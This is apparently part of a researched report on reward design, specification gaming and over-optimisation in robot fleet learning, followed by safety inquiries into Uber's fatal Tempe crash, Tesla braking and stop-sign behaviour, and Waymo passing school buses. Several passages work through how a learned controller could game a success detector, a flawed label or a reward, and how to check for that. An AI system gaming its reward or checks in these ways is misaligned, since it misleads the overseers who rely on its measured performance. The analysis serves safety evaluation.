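### Other rewards for other fleets

Three other projects used different training signals. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), robot arms practised mainly by pushing blocks around a table. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes Collective Experience Learning, the method used for the 96-robot fleet.

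| Project | Training signal | Role of people | Result | Measured besides success and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 for success, 0 otherwise | Correct robots, score final tests | Average score rose from 76% to 95% | Minor flaws and retries |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Imitation of the robots' own successes | Label attempts, reset scenes | Mean success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% | Step order and some harmful contact, as part of pass or fail |
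| Amin and colleagues | −1 per time step, large penalty for failure | Label attempts, correct robots, reset scenes | Successful jobs per hour more than doubled on two tasks | Several quality ratings, merged into one success label |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Predicted fall in the number of steps remaining | Watch the fleet, reset stations | Success on real robots rose from about 63% to 88% | Amount of training data needed |

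These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and scoring differ. Wang and colleagues and the 96-robot project both tested Amin and colleagues' method and got better results with their own. But both used adapted versions of Amin and colleagues' method, and the 96-robot project gave its version only one round of training.

#### Putting a price on time

The reward that Amin and colleagues used trades speed against failure. Their robots act 50 times a second and lose one point per action, so finishing ten seconds sooner saves 500 points. If the penalty for failure were 10,000 points (an invented figure), a shortcut that saved ten seconds would increase the expected reward as long as it raised the failure rate by less than about five percentage points. That might be a sensible trade-off for folding towels, but for making coffee it depends on what is labelled a failure. In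 the espresso tests, an attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds.

The controller learns from this reward indirectly, through a value model that estimates how many steps remain. The researchers use these estimates to mark each recorded action as positive or negative. The controller trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input, and is given the positive mark when it runs the robot. This favours its better recorded behaviour over untried actions. The researchers also restart each new round from the original pre-trained model, which they found helped avoid drift.

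In one experiment, the initial controller often folded a T-shirt incorrectly from one starting position. The researchers labelled a fold successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the controller succeeded 97% of the time. A looser label that accepted a collar facing down would have given training no signal to correct that mistake.

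#### Copying only successes

Collective Experience Learning uses no value model, so it can't favour actions that such a model overrates. Operators label each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the controller learns to imitate the robots' actions in the attempts that passed. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end, finds similar moments in attempts that passed, and trains on those moments more often. With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

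Imitating successes doesn't guarantee improvement. With 16 robots and no search for similar moments, phone-packing success was 64.2%, below the starting controller's 79.2%. With eight robots, even the full method made the controller worse on two tasks. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations where the controller fails.

This method can also over-optimise a flawed label, because keeping only the attempts that pass is a form of selection. Suppose a controller packs carefully in 90% of attempts and roughly in 10%. Careful attempts pass 90% of the time, but rough ones pass 95% because the label misses hidden damage. If each new version exactly copies the mix of methods in the passing attempts, rough packing will make up 16% of attempts after ten rounds, and the measured success rate will have risen slightly.

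#### A model that scores its own progress

Ghasemipour and colleagues needed the least human labelling. They trained a vision-language model on demonstrations both to choose actions and to predict $d$, the number of steps remaining before the robot reaches its goal. The reward for an action was

$$d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}},$$

and the attempt counted as a success once $d$ fell below a small threshold. One person could therefore watch three or four robots at once, and only had to reset a station if a block fell off the table or nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes.

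Under this reward, a robot gains little from the familiar trick of moving a block back and forth. Without discounting, the rewards in an attempt add up to the first prediction minus the last, so moving the block away and back earns nothing. The researchers discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. With that discount, endless progress of one step at a time would earn a total of 10, while endless movement back and forth would earn only about 0.5. A robot could still earn reward by reaching a position from which the model wrongly predicts that the goal is near.

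The researchers froze the copy of the model that calculates rewards, so training the controller can't alter it. But the frozen copy keeps its blind spots. In a simulated task with a peg and a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so the researchers added a bonus based on information from the simulator. A real robot would need another sensor to detect this. The researchers also point out that a model trained on demonstrations may misjudge failures that the demonstrations never showed.

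Of the four projects, this one comes closest to reporting over-optimisation. Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that training beyond the performance peak can lower the success rate, and they call for better ways to stop or restrain training to prevent "over-optimisation of the shaped reward". They leave the cause of the decline to future work, and Wahi's test would also require evidence that the predicted reward kept rising while success fell. In simulation, the researchers stopped training when success seemed to level off, which requires a measure of success other than the reward.

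### What a correction teaches

None of the four projects penalises a robot for needing help. If the reward only penalised interventions, a robot would score best by standing still. Adding a reward for success doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a robot succeeds alone in 60% of attempts and needs a person in the other 40%. If a success earns 1 point and an intervention loses 2, the average attempt scores −0.2, which is still worse than the 0 for doing nothing. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety or stop the robot from finishing.

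Amin and colleagues instead mark every human correction as a positive example, whatever the value model predicts. They acknowledge that this assumes experts always make good corrections, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Taking over also disrupts the task. In the 96-robot project, six people performed the five tasks by remote control and succeeded in about 81% of trials, compared with 97.3% for the final controllers. Completing a whole task remotely is different from correcting one slip, but the lower human success rate is still a reason not to treat every human action as right.

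The 96-robot project filtered human corrections before using them to build its starting controllers. The researchers kept corrections only from successful attempts and discarded the first moments after each takeover, when people may hesitate or move abruptly. During training, they also ignored the examples that the controller predicted worst. They caution that a large prediction error doesn't prove a correction was wrong. A correction that differs greatly from what the controller usually does will also produce a large error, so this filter may remove some of the most useful corrections.

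Supervisors also differ in when they step in, which changes what the robot can learn. If they take over early, they may prevent a breakage, but nobody finds out whether the robot would have recovered. Late takeovers show the robot how to recover from a bad position, but not how to avoid it. On three of the five tasks, training on corrections from a single robot could produce a worse controller than training on demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that the controller may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but the gains levelled off on two of these tasks and reversed on the third. This may be because operators can monitor only so many robots.

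A rescue can also make a risky action look safe. The following figures are invented:

| | Slow grip | Fast grip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip | 0% | 30% |
| Success if there is no slip | 90% | 100% |
| Success after a slip, robot alone | – | 20% |
| Success after a slip, with a rescue | – | 95% |
| Overall success, robot alone | 90% | 76% |
| Overall success, with rescues | 90% | 98.5% |

If a person corrects every slip and the attempt still earns the full reward, the data will favour the fast grip. That would be a mistake unless the robot learned to recover as well as the person does. Wang and colleagues give corrected attempts the same final reward as unaided ones, so their method could in principle make this mistake. They don't report that it did, and their final tests gave full marks for a step only if the robot completed it on its own.

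### Would gaming have shown up?

None of the four papers reports a robot that triggered a success detector without completing its task, or that raised its throughput by doing worse work. How reassuring this is depends on whether the researchers measured anything that would have revealed such behaviour.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used the strictest tests. A robot failed if it skipped a step or did the steps in the wrong order. It also failed if it moved a vase by more than 2 cm while arranging flowers, or poked the table while assembling a stool. These rules would catch many physical shortcuts. Each final controller ran 120 trials without human help.

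Amin and colleagues made throughput harder to game by counting only successful jobs per hour, so a robot gained nothing by failing quickly. For the mixed laundry task, they measured performance on button-up shirts, which were among the hardest items, so a robot couldn't improve its score by choosing easier items such as socks. In a home with a mixed basket, a robot scored on folded items per hour could do so.

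Wang and colleagues reported that the average time per attempt on the longer tasks fell by about 24 seconds compared with the reference policy. Scores on those tasks also rose, so quicker failures are unlikely to explain the drop, even though the average included failed attempts.

The project by Ghasemipour and colleagues was the most exposed to specification gaming, because the same model supplied both the reward and the success signal. They describe the success detector as very robust. People could test this directly by reviewing a sample of the attempts it marked as successful, early and late in training. If the share of false positives rose, the controller would probably be learning to exploit the detector.

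Tests on the trained tasks also can't show whether a controller has lost other abilities. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes tests of other abilities for PEAR, a system that trained a robot model using only rewards for task success in simulation. The trained model succeeded in 60% of trials on a real two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none. The trained model also showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision.

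Gaming can also occur with human labels, as when the simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. None of the four projects lists damage, contact force or wear as a separate outcome in its main results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. A robot could crack the charger inside a phone box and then close the box neatly, and both the training label and the final test might count this as a success. Opening a sample of the finished boxes would reveal the damage.

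## Braking and stopping at Uber and Tesla

A car that brakes for shadows annoys its passengers and risks being hit from behind, so its makers have good reason to reduce unnecessary braking, as Uber and Tesla both tried to do. A company that judges such a change only by how many people are annoyed may not notice that its cars have also stopped braking for some real hazards. Tesla's cars have also rolled through stop signs, as many human drivers do, which raises the related problem that a controller that copies people will copy their bad habits too.

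### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

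Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
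| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm and gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software could predict that somebody would cross outside a marked crossing only if it had tracked that person consistently as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they often encountered people crossing in such places.

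### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

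If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would avoid the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The suppressed second is the best-known detail of the crash, but it probably wasn't the most important one. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. To stop in that distance from 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, it needed a steady deceleration of

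$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which was above Uber's limit. The limit on how fast the braking could increase was even more restrictive, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to go from nothing to 7 m/s². Braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 31 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the impact speed down to about 23 mph. (These are rough figures that ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.)

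The software had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to predict where the woman was going. When it first detected her, she was about 107 metres away, and the car could have stopped in time by decelerating at less than 2 m/s², which is gentler than an emergency stop.

### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, the companies removed both obstacles. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors.

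With the Volvo system off, the operator was the main protection. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom checked the video from inside its cars.

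The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

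The NTSB's probable-cause statement does not mention the suppression of braking. In separate findings, the NTSB concluded that Uber had made testing on public roads riskier by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. The NTSB therefore treated these design choices as hazards, but its report does not support the common summary that a filter for false alarms caused the crash.

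Uber later removed the suppression in stages and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. A slower car has more time to react and less need to brake hard, so the result doesn't show that the suppression was unnecessary at the old speeds.

### Reports of pressure for a smoother ride

Journalists reported another motive for braking less. According to an article reposted by the security-news site HITB, Uber circulated a document in November 2017 that asked engineers to think about "rider experience metrics" and to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride. Two days later, an email announced that Uber was turning off the car's ability to make emergency decisions such as braking hard. Business Insider, which obtained the documents and interviewed employees, reported that Uber made the decision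 partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April 2018.

Business Insider also reported, citing half a dozen employees and documents, that the head of the self-driving unit wanted to show impressive mileage figures. The total rose from one million test miles in September 2017 to more than three million at the time of the crash. The NTSB's report is consistent with part of this account, since Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. An Uber spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had switched to one operator "slowly". According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi admitted that "we have screwed up" when employees questioned him about the reports at a staff meeting.

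The reported motive is consistent with the one Uber gave the NTSB, because a false alarm is also a bad experience for a passenger. People wrote the braking rule, so this was not specification gaming by a learned controller. If the press reports are right, it may have been over-optimisation by the company, with bad experiences per ride as the proxy. But neither the press reports nor the NTSB provides the measurements needed to apply Wahi's test.

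### False and missed braking

4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on these reports, points out that a car can't brake for every pedestrian standing at the kerb, so its makers must decide how likely a hazard has to be before the car reacts. The easiest way to make the ride smoother is to raise that threshold.

Suppose a car's sensors flag 10,000 possible hazards, of which only 100 are real. The table shows three invented settings.

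| Setting | False braking rate | Missed braking rate | Needless brakings | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 1% | 495 | 1 |
| Middle | 1% | 5% | 99 | 5 |
| Smooth | 0.1% | 20% | 10 | 20 |

Changing from the cautious setting to the smooth one eliminates 98% of the needless braking, but the car misses 20 times as many hazards.

The best setting depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless braking. If it is $k$ times as bad, the total harm is

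$$\text{needless brakings} + k \times \text{missed hazards}.$$

The smooth setting does the least harm if $k$ is below about 6, and the cautious setting does the least if $k$ is above 99. An attentive driver lowers $k$ by catching most of the car's misses. Uber's design relied on such a driver, so its threshold was much more dangerous when the driver was watching television.

Complaints are a poor measure of this trade-off. Drivers notice when a car slows down for no reason. If it fails to slow for a real obstacle and the driver brakes in time, the driver may see that as ordinary supervision and not report it. Even if drivers reported one in ten errors of each kind, complaints in this example would fall from about 50 to 3 as the car became more dangerous.

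Better sensors or a better-trained model can also reduce complaints, by reducing both kinds of error at once. The complaint count alone is not enough to tell whether the system has improved in this way or the threshold has been raised.

### Tesla's unneeded braking

In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into sudden braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, covering about 695,000 vehicles from model years 2021 and 2022. According to its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically complained that their car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, although the lane ahead was clear. Cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance mode was on at the time. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely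 or leave their lanes.

NHTSA had received 99 such complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the time it opened the inquiry. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates eventually brought the total to about 25,900. Some of the data were consistent with a change Tesla made in mid-2021, when it stopped using radar with its cameras and began to rely on cameras alone.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and identified no collisions. It closed the inquiry in a document dated 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

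It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the updates. NHTSA observed that complaints had coincided with publicity, including the opening of its inquiry, so fading attention could also have reduced them. The closing document gives no yearly figures for 2022 or 2023, which would show whether complaints fell soon after the updates. It also gives no figures for missed braking, so it is unclear whether the updates made the software better at distinguishing shadows from obstacles or just less likely to brake.

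Tesla's cars kept automatic emergency braking, a safeguard that Uber's had lost. It was separate from the driver-assistance modes and stayed active whether or not they were on, so a close parallel with the Tempe crash is doubtful.

A count of needless braking would not reveal failures to respond to hazards, which would appear in other records. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a separate federal inquiry into how Tesla's software performs in glare, fog and dust. The inquiry, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers nine recorded crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. Nothing connects those crashes to the braking updates.

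### Two cars that stopped on freeways

In late August and early September 2026, news outlets covered two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in moving traffic. According to The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, a lorry hit a Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October 2025. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

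The news site Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports that Tesla had filed with the regulator. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Arizona car's driver assistance as verified as engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* explains that "verified as engaged" means the system was on at some point within 30 seconds of the impact. This doesn't establish that the system stopped the car.

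Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* claims that Tesla's data can explain the Florida stop, but its only evidence is that driver assistance was engaged. The day after the crash, the Florida Highway Patrol said it was unclear why the car had stopped, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025).

Needless braking may have caused these crashes, but they don't match the pattern in the closed inquiry. Both cars were 2020 models, which that inquiry didn't cover, and the cars in those complaints slowed without stopping. A driver may instead have stopped the car, or a part may have failed.

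Alternatively, the software may have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. The OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports, describes a case in which a drunk driver fell asleep and her Tesla stopped on the highway. Stopping would then be a design choice that accepts the danger of a stationary car on a highway to avoid the danger of a moving car with nobody in charge. Logs of the alerts, the driver's inputs and the car's planned movements could help distinguish these explanations.

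### Rolling stops

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. FSD is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, and it requires an attentive driver. The car could do this only at junctions where every approach had a stop sign, and only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. This was not specification gaming, because engineers had chosen the behaviour.

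Later versions of FSD learned much of their driving from recordings of people. This creates a different risk, because many drivers slow to a crawl at stop signs instead of stopping. Imitation training rewards the system for matching the recordings, whether or not the recorded driver obeyed the law.

Suppose drivers stop fully at 10% of stop signs and roll through the rest at 5 mph. What a controller learns from them depends on how its makers train and run it:

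- If training penalises the squared error in speed, the best single prediction is the average, 4.5 mph. The controller never stops fully.
- If it learns the probability of each behaviour and then picks the likeliest one, it rolls through every time.
- If it picks at random according to those probabilities, it stops fully 10% of the time.

The last result follows from the usual training penalty. If $p$ is the share of full stops in the recordings and $q$ the probability that the controller gives to a full stop, the average penalty is

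$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. More recordings of the same kind would only make the controller's estimate of the habit more precise. This differs from the labelling faults at comma.ai, because here the recordings can be perfectly accurate.

One remedy is to give full stops more weight in training. If each counts $w$ times, their effective share becomes

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

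To raise the share of full stops in the training data from 10% to 90%, developers would have to count each full stop 81 times. They could instead discard all the rolling stops, but they would still need to check why the remaining drivers stopped. If most stopped because another car was coming, the controller might learn to stop for traffic and still roll through an empty junction. To prevent this, the developers would need to include full stops at empty junctions in the training data or add a rule that requires a stop at every sign.

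Human corrections could bring rolling stops back. A driver who finds a full stop too slow may press the accelerator, and a company that treats every such press as a correction would train the car to roll through stops.

Other common offences carry the same risk. In October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate, and even if the speeding were confirmed, that would not show that the cars had learned it from people.

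### Red lights and wrong lanes

A larger inquiry concerns violations that are harder to explain as common habits. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The regulator had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD ran a red light at a junction and collided with another vehicle. In other reports, cars crossed into oncoming lanes, tried to turn the wrong way into a road or went straight from a turn-only lane.

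People often roll through stop signs, but they seldom wait at a red light and then drive into the junction while it is still red, as at least some of the Teslas appeared to do. NHTSA has not published a cause. The software may have misread the signal, followed one meant for another lane, or generalised wrongly from right turns on red, which American drivers can usually make after stopping.

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout or signals contributed. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. A fix for one junction might leave the same weakness elsewhere, in which case good results in Joppa would be weak evidence about the rest of the road network.

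Tesla says FSD needs the driver's full, constant attention, and the driver remains legally responsible. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car's behaviour gives the driver a fair chance to intervene. A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to expect the car to move off. As in Tempe, a human supervisor is a weak safeguard if the system gives no warning of what it is about to do.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The increase doesn't show that violations had become more frequent, since publicity may have prompted more people to complain. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which would allow the agency to calculate a rate. It also asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signals the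 car had detected and the movements it had planned. Those records could show whether the software misread a red light or identified it correctly and drove through it. NHTSA also asked about every relevant software change and the reason for it.

Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment when the inquiry became public, but released an FSD update that week. According to Sina, Tesla later told NHTSA it had to review about 8,313 records by hand while answering several other requests, and received an extension to 23 February 2026. As of 2 September 2026, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

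## Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's taxis have no driver to correct a mistake, so the company relies heavily on its crash record to show that they are safe. That record is much better than that of human drivers. But in the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. These violations did not show up in the crash record, and they continued after a software update that Waymo expected to solve the problem.

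American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. In Texas, other drivers must stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals.

### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off. A news report led NHTSA to open an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had very likely been others.

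The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own videos. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). An assistant police chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The videos showed 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November.

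Waymo was also investigating, and gave NHTSA its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found a software fault. Waymo decided on 30 October to correct it outside the normal release schedule, and installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD to reassure it about the updates. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), said that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

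Those five violations show that the reassurance came too early. They all happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software, so they aren't enough to conclude that the update failed.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The word "recall" is misleading here, because no car had to go back to a workshop and every car had the update by 17 November. The recall therefore changed nothing on the road, and any violation after 17 November involved an updated car.

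### After the update

On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described it as a further test of the software. Waymo called it "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. Hafezizadeh said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

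The session may still have been useful, because engineers would have needed time to turn the recordings into a new release. But recordings of light patterns mainly help software recognise that a bus is loading. The fault described in the recall arose when a car was already stopping or stopped for the bus, so these recordings would not have shown whether Waymo had corrected it.

The violation count is also weak evidence that the update worked. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded about eight in the roughly five school weeks between 17 November and mid-January, assuming three weeks of holidays. Its total rose by five. If the update had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in five chance of five or fewer violations. The number of Waymo cars on the road may also have changed.

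On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total confidential.

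Most of the violations could come after the update even if it had cut the weekly rate by more than half. If the rate fell from 1.5 a week to 0.6, for example, there would be about 20 violations in the 13 weeks before the update and 21 in the 35 school weeks after it. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, and there must be enough of those encounters to rule out chance.

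Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

### Several causes

Waymo traced the recalled behaviour to a software feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and to a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new method arrived with a release dated 20 August and reached much of the fleet in mid-September. With it, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The update gave waiting for the bus priority over getting out of the way.

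The fault explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, although the Reuters report in Claims Journal gives six. If the first was in May, it came months before the August release. Waymo said only that a software issue had "contributed" to the incidents, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

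| Date | Incident | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-September 2025 | Early violations in Atlanta and Austin | No specific cause |
| 22 September | Car drove around a bus in Atlanta | Waymo said the car couldn't see the lights or stop sign from its angle |
| 25 September to 14 November | 12 citations | Software concluded that the car was in the way |
| 1 December | Car passed a bus in Austin | No specific cause |
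| 12 January 2026 | Car stopped in Austin, asked for help, then passed the bus | Remote worker gave a wrong answer |
| 14 January | Car passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin | No specific cause |

The NTSB opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident of 12 January. The Waymo car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

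The November update could not have prevented the worker's mistake. Better training, a clearer video feed, or a rule that sends any doubtful case to a second person might have. The software may also have contributed, because it referred the question to the worker instead of resolving it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

Hafezizadeh observed that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops and then goes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, notes that a stop sign on a bus means something quite different. He would expect rare situations with special rules to be hard for end-to-end learning, in which developers train a system as a whole to go from sensor readings to driving. He stresses that he is not claiming to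 know the cause of the incidents.

Waymo says the recalled software made a wrong prediction and then put two rules in the wrong order. The resulting behaviour looks a little like specification gaming, because the car followed an instruction to keep out of the way when it should have waited. But nothing published suggests that training favoured passing buses because doing so scored well.

It is also unproven that Waymo over-optimised. If it approved the August release because predictions were better on average, it could have missed any that were worse around school buses. But Waymo hasn't said publicly why it approved the release. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the metrics Waymo used in its tests and investigations of this behaviour, which might help settle the question.

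### What the cameras added

Waymo's own monitoring found some of the problem. It detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove past the stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the recalled fault. The recall report doesn't specify where it happened, or whether the October study of rising violations began before or after the Atlanta incident became news. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it learned of each incident.

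The Austin videos were valuable because they came from outside the company and didn't depend on its software. If a car fails to detect that a bus is loading, its logs may not record a violation, but the bus camera still records the car.

The cameras also explain why so many of the known violations happened in Austin, which accounts for less than 8% of the miles in Waymo's published crash figures. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass a bus. A city without bus cameras could have the same rate of violations, but few of them might be reported.

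### How the crash record can still be good

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers.

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 |
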